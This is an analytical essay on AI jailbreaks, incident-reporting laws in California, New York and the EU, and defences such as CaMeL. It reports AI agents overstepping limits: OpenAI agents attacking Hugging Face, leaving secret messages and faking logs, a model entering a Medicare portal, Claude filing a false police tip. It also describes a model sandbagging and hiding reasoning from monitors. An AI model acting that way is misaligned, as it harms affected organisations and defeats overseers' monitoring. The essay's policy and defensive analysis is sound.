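Old jailbreaks often seem to survive a change of model. The security company 0DIN says in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that eleven jailbreaks from its existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's release. 0DIN sells protection against such attacks, and the count doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. Still, developers should try known jailbreaks on a new model before releasing it, because doing so takes little effort.

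Blocking the exact prompts would not fully fix the reported problem. CERT/CC found that nearly identical wording worked on many companies' models and took this as a sign of a "systemic weakness". DeepSeek disagreed, calling the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw. Either way, a model that one nested story can jailbreak may be vulnerable to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, just by combining simple public techniques.

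Training a model on attacks that have already succeeded does not solve this problem. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the researcher Jasmine Cui compares it to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, which can never be complete.

Shared causes also make it harder to decide which reports to pay for. Anthropic pays one bounty for several software vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. For example, it is working on a general fix for flaws that let commands get past the permission screen in Claude Code, its programming agent, and expects to close many new reports of these flaws as duplicates. This is fair when one fix will repair them all. If Anthropic applied the same rule to jailbreaks, it could dismiss almost any new fictional trick as a duplicate of Inception, and researchers would have little reason to report the variations needed to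 train a detector.

Closing a jailbreak report with a measurement would be more honest and would give Kuszmar and Anthropic a number to debate. The company could record which model and safeguards it tested, that the original prompts failed in 300 attempts, and that rewritten versions succeeded 2% of the time. It could then rerun the same tests on every new model and reopen the report if the success rate rose.

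## Legal duties to report incidents

Researchers can usually choose whether to report a jailbreak to a developer, but developers may be legally required to report failures to the government. California and the European Union already have such rules for the most advanced models, and New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules mostly cover serious harm, so they don't cover most jailbreaks. In 2026, California officials decided that the state's rules also did not cover a cyberattack by OpenAI's own agents.

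### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

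- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out this behaviour don't count.

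A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An agent that stole $900 million without hurting anyone would probably not qualify.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and two of the four kinds require someone to have been hurt. It therefore does little to make companies warn of a danger before anyone is injured.

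The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report later.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases involving physical harm.

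### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The amendment brought the law, including its definition of a critical safety incident, much closer to California's. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for a report's contents.

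The main difference between New York's and California's incident reporting rules is the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, gives it as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run that state's scheme, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

New York's deadline may be less strict than it looks. Before the final amendment, Berman and Oberfield (*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025) wrote that the 72 hours would run from when a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model has injured someone, but takes until 21 March to decide that the event meets the legal definition. On that reading, New York's deadline would be 24 March. California's would be 16 March if "discovering" an incident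 means learning of the event, though a company might argue that it also requires recognising that the event qualifies.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

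The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets more exact deadlines. Once a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other kinds of harm. The five-day category matters because the Act's definition doesn't explicitly list cyberattacks.

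| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |

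### Federal law

Congress had not overridden the state laws by late 2026. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The Trump administration wants a single national approach, and Wiley's note describes New York's law as in tension with that aim. Illinois has also passed a law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

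Both California and New York allow for a federal alternative. California's emergency office can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict, and a developer that follows it counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. This would spare companies duplicate reports, but only if the federal government writes such a rule. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the White House has so far given companies a self-regulatory framework.

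### A jailbreak that harms nobody

A jailbreak with no known harm does not have to be reported under any of these definitions. California's deception category does not cover a user manipulating a model, because it applies to models that deceive their developers. Under the EU's rules, a jailbreak would have to be reported only if it led to one of the listed harms or formed part of a serious cybersecurity breach.

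By this standard, Anthropic would not have had to tell California about the bypass that Amazon found in Claude Fable 5, even though the bypass prompted the federal government to force the model offline. Officials would have to rely on voluntary arrangements, such as Anthropic's later promise to tell them about significant jailbreaks.

It is reasonable to exclude harmless jailbreaks from reporting duties, because developers find so many that an office receiving them all would struggle to pick out the dangerous ones. But a universal jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous before anyone uses it, and a government that learns of it only after someone is injured cannot help prevent that injury. A better rule might require reports of jailbreaks above a certain severity, once developers agree on how to measure severity.

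### Three incidents in 2026

In three incidents that became public in 2026, companies' own agents acted on outside systems during tests or research tasks without being jailbroken by an outsider.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company detected it | When the affected organisation knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July, over about two and a half days | Days later, after Hugging Face told OpenAI | Before OpenAI | 21 July |
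| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September, by email | 24 September |
| Philadelphia police | July | Within about two months | About two months later | By 9 October |

#### Hugging Face

In July about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

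*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

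Snow's answer is easy to understand for three of the four categories, since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, the research group METR found in an independent report that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law's exception for testing covers only evaluations designed to draw out deception, and this was a test of hacking ability. The state could still argue that the behaviour did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but hundreds of agents attacking another company together is at least some evidence of that risk.

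The timing also made it hard for the state to judge. OpenAI published its detailed account on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, and METR's report came out late that month. If the office based its view on what OpenAI had disclosed by the hearing, it should have reconsidered the question in September.

The EU's Code comes closer to covering the attack, because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But it is unclear whether the Act's duties applied, because they are aimed mainly at models that companies offer in Europe, and the agents ran on experimental models. New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would have raised the same difficulties as California's.

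#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs gained access to non-public parts of a government website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that both sides found no evidence of access to personal records. OpenAI says its model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining.

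Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives the most detailed timeline. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier tests. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

OpenAI told Australia about the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI hadn't noticed anything for about the first 58 days, so a reporting deadline would have made no difference during that time. It then took about 26 days to tell Australia, which is longer than the 15-day limit in California's SB 53, although that law would not have applied to an incident with no injuries and little damage.

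The agency was slow too. Staff read the email the next day but did not tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, until 15 September, and did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. Reporting an incident quickly achieves little if the report goes to an inbox that staff check only once a day.

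Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that he objected to how long OpenAI had taken to disclose it. He also called the incident "unacceptable" (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Three other government systems may have been affected. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

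#### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic included the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published on 9 October 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

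The tip would not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, since it injured nobody and had no connection to a catastrophe. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so Anthropic may have used too little computing power to train it for it to count as a frontier model. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving less powerful models but doesn't require it.

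An early warning would still have been useful, because a detective could have spent a week on the tip or questioned somebody it named. The police needed to know that the tip was false, and Anthropic could have told them so in one sentence.

SB 53 would not have required the company in any of the three cases to tell the organisation its agent had affected. It requires companies to inform the state, and it lets officials pass reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York and the EU also direct reports to regulators. These AI laws don't require companies to notify victims, who need the information most urgently, though other laws, such as those on personal data, may.

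### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which are much broader than SB 53's reporting rules. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes several allegations about OpenAI's safeguards:

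- OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- It deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments that it builds into its public models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment.
- It broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept strict control over such tests.

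The complaint also states that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which Bonta considers evidence of alarming gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If so, the company had some warning well before July, though people often recognise warning signs only in hindsight.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the rest and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily edited messages.

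No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI says that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations.

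Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents, as the Philadelphia case shows. But whether OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, as alleged, depends on what it promised and what its staff knew.

Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter far more than the penalties.

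### Fast reports and accurate reports

Companies have good reason to investigate before they report. Early accounts are often wrong, as when Anthropic corrected its claim about how fast Claude worked in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A mistaken report can also lead an agency to search for a breach that never happened. The Medicare case was still in dispute after OpenAI had investigated for weeks, so a report filed within three days would have been incomplete.

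An affected organisation needs to be told of an incident early enough to protect its evidence. Suppose Services Australia kept its detailed logs for 60 days. If OpenAI had notified it in mid-August, about 58 days after the access on 18 June, investigators could still have saved the log entries from that day. By 10 September those entries would have been gone, and the agency would have had to rely more on OpenAI's account of what its model did.

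The EU's Code deals with this by splitting the report into stages. A company sends an initial report within days, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's option to amend a report could work similarly. A company could report on the third day that one of its agents appears to have accessed a system, and explain how on the thirtieth. This seems better than waiting for a complete account, as long as regulators don't punish companies for honest mistakes in the first version.

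A short deadline can also discourage a company from investigating closely, especially if the time is counted from when the company itself decides that an incident has occurred. Regulators could reduce this problem by counting from when the company has good reason to suspect an incident. They would receive more false alarms, but a four-item form is quick to read.

Reporting deadlines don't help when nobody has noticed the incident. In the Medicare case, better monitoring could have saved up to 58 days and faster reporting up to 26. Governments that want earlier warnings therefore have to care about how well companies monitor their agents, which was a large part of Bonta's complaint.

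### Confidential reports and public ones

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. According to its website, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can file these reports. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary with anonymised totals. The EU also treats the information companies give it as confidential.

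Keeping incident reports confidential has advantages. A detailed public report could help attackers copy an incident before the affected organisation has repaired its system, and companies may tell an official more if their competitors' lawyers won't see it. Voluntary exchanges between developers also depend on promises of confidentiality.

The Hugging Face case shows the limits of relying on companies to decide what becomes public. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, but according to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They also looked at only 18 days of activity. Their report was valuable, but it couldn't establish whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier.

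Publicity also seems to prompt further disclosures. After OpenAI announced the attack, the public learned of other incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Some of these might have come out anyway, but a company that hears how a rival's agents misbehaved has good reason to search its own records.

Under a sensible arrangement, the affected organisation would hear first, within a day or two, through a contact who will act on the warning. The regulator would receive a confidential report soon afterwards, and the public would get an account once the repair was finished or a fixed period had passed. Companies could leave out technical details that would help attackers, but they would have to give the date and say how long they took to notice the incident. They would also have to name the affected organisation unless it had a strong reason to stay anonymous.

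### Changing the threshold

The public will learn little from California's annual summary if hardly any incidents qualify. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Readers of an empty summary could not tell whether the year was safe, companies were breaking the law, or the serious incidents fell outside the definition.

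In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) call on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. In 2024, the company had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the attack.

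SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so lawmakers would have to change that themselves. The simplest change would be to add unauthorised access by a developer's own model to someone else's computer system, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents. It might not cover the false tip, because anyone can fill in a police department's public form. A separate duty to tell affected organisations would therefore still be useful.

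## Whether a lasting fix is possible

Reporting laws assume that AI systems will keep failing. Developers assume the same when they pay for bounties and round-the-clock response teams. A lasting fix would make much of this work unnecessary, but the usual view is that nobody has one and that security work has to continue for as long as a model is in use. The argument for this has four premises:

1. No known method guarantees that a general-purpose model will resist every harmful input.
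2. Attackers adapt once a defence is in place.
3. Models, their tools and the jobs people give them keep changing.
4. What counts as dangerous shifts as other tools improve.

All four hold up fairly well, but they don't show that every defence will fail.

### No guarantee against every input

In its June 2026 statement on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suspected that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to at least narrow ones. OpenAI says that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

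Companies benefit from saying this because it makes any particular failure look normal. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, reached a similar view. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried to break. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have supplied.

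There is also a theoretical argument against a lasting fix. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's red team, cites a proof that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will make the model produce it. The proof matters less in practice because an attacker still has to find that prompt, which could be longer than the model accepts, and a separate classifier could block the answer. It is easier to defend the paper's practical advice that anyone who lets a model read untrusted text should assume it may output anything, including any private information it can access.

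Some newer models have resisted jailbreaks better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that several hundred thousand prompts across four models uncovered no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But FAR.AI used a representative set of attacks, not every possible one, and warns that its result does not certify either model as secure. The premise therefore stands, but only as a claim about current methods.

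### Attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections failed against attackers who adapted to them. Real attackers also adapt, as when the espionage group GTG-20006 had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

However, adapting takes effort, and many attackers may not bother. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that real attackers mostly use simple methods, because jailbreaking most models took little effort when they wrote. If it becomes harder, some attackers will give up and others will move to an easier target, as Zhipu's researchers did when Fable's safeguards spoiled their attempt to copy it. Driving attackers to another model protects the company that made the first one, but not necessarily the public.

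The provider of a hosted model can also adapt, and continuous security depends on this advantage. A published defence stays fixed while attackers study it and adapt their attacks. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's safeguards at any time without announcing it, so a jailbreak that took a month to develop may stop working.

### Models, tools and uses change

Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, 10 to 12 weeks apart. A new version can be worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, released with fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

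A defence can also weaken without being attacked, because the model it protects is replaced. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks and prompt injections much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is harder to monitor. Some of OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra has more control over that reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall, and most of the evidence that it is harder to monitor comes from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something. Still, a company that simply kept its old monitors would have overestimated how well they worked on the new model.

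As models become more capable, attackers can gain new ways to exploit them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can follow harmful instructions in encoded text that smaller models can't read. They also tested a model that usually refused harmful requests in text but was much easier to jailbreak through images. AISI adds that an attacker and a capable model may be able to communicate in a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

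A successful jailbreak may also give attackers access to more capability than it used to. In its December 2025 report, AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks. A year later, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI had built.

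Companies choose some of this change. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks creates some of the security work it describes as unavoidable. A bank that keeps one approved version of a model and adds no new tools has less to recheck, although attackers will still learn more about that version over time.

### Danger depends on what else is available

Under Anthropic's draft severity scale from July 2026, a jailbreak's rating falls once other tools can do what it unlocks. For hacking, this can happen quickly. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A safeguard that withholds a new hacking ability may therefore matter for only about half a year.

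This sometimes gives defenders less to do. For example, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 find flaws in source code, a use that Fable 5's classifiers had often blocked. But wide availability reduces only what one more jailbreak adds. If three companies' models will explain how to make a poison, each company can truthfully say that its model adds little to the other two, even though the poison is just as deadly. A company can reasonably use the changing baseline to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it should be much more reluctant to use it as a reason to drop protections against weapons that could kill thousands of people.

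### What follows from the premises

Together, the premises show that passing one test before release can't establish that a model is secure for good. A company that hosts a general-purpose model has to keep testing it, watching for attacks, repairing its safeguards and reviewing what it blocks for as long as people can use it.

The premises don't show that defences never improve or that a determined attacker will always win. But monitoring and repair may not be enough, since a company could update its classifiers every day and still run a dangerous service.

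A better method may still be found. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete", but they are fairly optimistic about prompt injection. They expect it to develop as buffer overflows did, a software flaw that was a serious problem in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated these flaws, but safer design and several layers of defence brought them largely under control.

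### Designs that limit what an agent can do

One response to the argument is to stop relying on the model to resist attacks. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, protects an agent from prompt injection by separating the user's instructions from everything else the agent reads. It works in three steps:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. It does not read any untrusted material.
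2. A "quarantined" model reads the emails, web pages and other outside material. It can't use any tools.
3. Conventional software runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before every action.

In the resignation-letter attack on Atlas, CaMeL's privileged model would have planned only the steps for the out-of-office reply. Even if the email had fooled the quarantined model, that model could not have added a step to send a letter to the chief executive.

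An attacker could instead try to change the data used in a legitimate step, such as the address the agent sends a report to. The software can detect that the new address came from a stranger's email and block its use.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, while agents completed tasks about as well as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the agent's tools, marking outside text as untrusted, and repeating the user's request after that text. That loss may shrink further as models get better at planning and writing code.

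These results are impressive, and the protection should last longer than a retrained model's because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The quarantined model would still have no tools however an attacker reworded the malicious email.

CaMeL's protection still depends on security rules that someone has to write, and a careless rule can let data out or block legitimate work. The quarantined model can also give a wrong answer without using any tool. In the earlier recruiter example, a hidden line in a CV could still lead the model to recommend the candidate, because recommending candidates is its task. CaMeL also works best when the agent can plan a task before it reads anything untrusted. If a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in an email, the privileged model can't write a useful plan without the email's contents.

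Agents that work together create another difficulty, because a prompt injection can pass from one to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines such attacks, including those that start with an instruction planted in a database that one agent reads. The second agent must be able to identify the text as coming from an untrusted source, even though another agent sent it.

CaMeL also does not defend against jailbreaks. It treats the user's request as trusted, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. When someone asks for help with a biological weapon, the harm comes from the answer itself, so restricting the model's tools would not prevent it. A company that adopts CaMeL could spend less time responding to new wordings of prompt injections, but it would still need its classifiers and monitoring for jailbreaks.

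### How much work a jailbreak takes

The best evidence against pessimism about jailbreaks is that experts now need much longer to find them in some systems. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak to the first, and more than 7 hours to develop a new one for the second. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, gives a newer figure for OpenAI's latest chatbot at the time. AISI's work on Fable 5 followed in June.

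| System tested by AISI | What testers wanted | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| First system, 2024–25 | Help with biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second system, six months later | Help with biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot, May 2026 | Hacking tips | About 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Answers to single hacking questions | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Several malicious steps in a row | About 2 days |

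The first two rows show a roughly 40-fold increase. The later rows don't continue that trend, because they concern hacking, and AISI's Fable 5 jailbreaks were not necessarily universal. They are still encouraging, since safeguards outside biology used to be much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads an AISI red team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. If hacking safeguards now take hours to break, companies have probably extended some of their stronger protection for biology to hacking.

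The results don't show how hard the next jailbreak will be to find. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could greatly reduce the expert time needed to find one, even if the safeguards stay the same. Once someone shares a working jailbreak, others may need only minutes to use it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest asking whether an attack costs more than the attacker can gain from it. Seven hours of expert work is a lot for someone who wants a scam email but trivial for an intelligence agency. A real attacker on a monitored service also has to replace banned accounts, which can add to the cost. AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts, so the improvement probably does most to stop people with little skill or money.

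### Harm that a repair can't undo

Monitoring and repair limit how often an attack works, but they can't undo its first success. A bank may be able to recover money that a hijacked agent sent, and a user with a backup can restore files it deleted. But nobody can make a stranger forget the contents of a forwarded email, or make someone forget a workable plan for a weapon that they got through a jailbreak.

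A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how strong prevention would have to be. Suppose attackers make 1,000 independent attempts a year to cause some irreversible harm, and a company wants less than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds:

1 − (1 − *p*)^1,000 < 0.01, so *p* must be below about 0.00001

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 can succeed against a safeguard, testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a single success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so even a test this large would probably overestimate the safeguard's strength. Repairing the safeguard within an hour of the first success would not change the calculation.

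For this kind of harm, a company needs protections that work before an attack succeeds. It could delay large payments for a day so the user has time to cancel them, or keep deleted files for a month.

A developer can also restrict who gets the most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to rely on a classifier to infer a stranger's intentions from a prompt. But it depends on careful vetting and on approved organisations protecting their accounts, and criminals have already stolen keys from legitimate customers.

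### Models that nobody can recall

Almost everything a company can do after an attack requires control of the model. Developers of open-weight models give up that control when they publish the weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers. The developers can't see what those users ask and have no accounts to ban. If the US government's order of June 2026 had concerned an open-weight model, Anthropic could not have switched off the copies people already had.

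AISI explains that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and disable any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't fix jailbreaks in copies it doesn't host. Davies says open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Independent researchers can examine the model closely, and smaller companies can build on it. A law firm can use the model without sending its clients' documents to anyone else.

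As the main alternative to later repair, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that a jailbreak has less to extract. In October 2026 AISI reported tests of this approach on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and selective, but a skilled group with the missing data may be able to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data.

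Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. If the gap of 4 to 7 months applied to Fable 5, an open model with similar hacking skills would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Fable 5's safeguards would then have only delayed attackers' access to those skills.

That delay can still be useful. AISI calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a new ability but attackers can't yet easily use it. Software companies could use a few months to find and patch many of the flaws that the next open model would expose. The buffer helps less in biology, because a country can't prepare for a new disease in half a year the way a company can patch a program.

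### When continuous improvement becomes an excuse

A company could misuse the argument for continuous security, which holds that no model is perfectly secure and every company has to keep repairing its safeguards. It might release a badly protected model and promise to improve it later, and each jailbreak would then look like a normal part of the process.

FAR.AI's tests are good evidence against that excuse. FAR.AI used the same attacks on all four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

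| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every area tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The most resistant models would cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers were already using suitable defences. The dollar figures depend on FAR.AI's own tools and assume an attacker who makes little effort, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. Google has since released Gemini 4.

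No model has a perfect defence, but that doesn't excuse one that can be broken for $58. In AISI's data from a large public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences.

The opposite standard, allowing no jailbreaks at all, would be just as unhelpful, since Anthropic was probably right that it would stop nearly all new releases. FAR.AI proposes an intermediate minimum standard based on defences that leading developers already use. A model that fails it is vulnerable to attacks that competitors know how to stop, though a model that meets it may still be insecure. Governments that adopt the standard should have experts outside FAR.AI review it.

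A minimum standard of this kind would have to rise as defences improve, and companies would have to meet it before releasing a model. Microsoft used repeated rounds of red teaming and repair to make its Phi-3 models safer. Because Phi-3's weights are public, any round carried out after release could improve only the next version.
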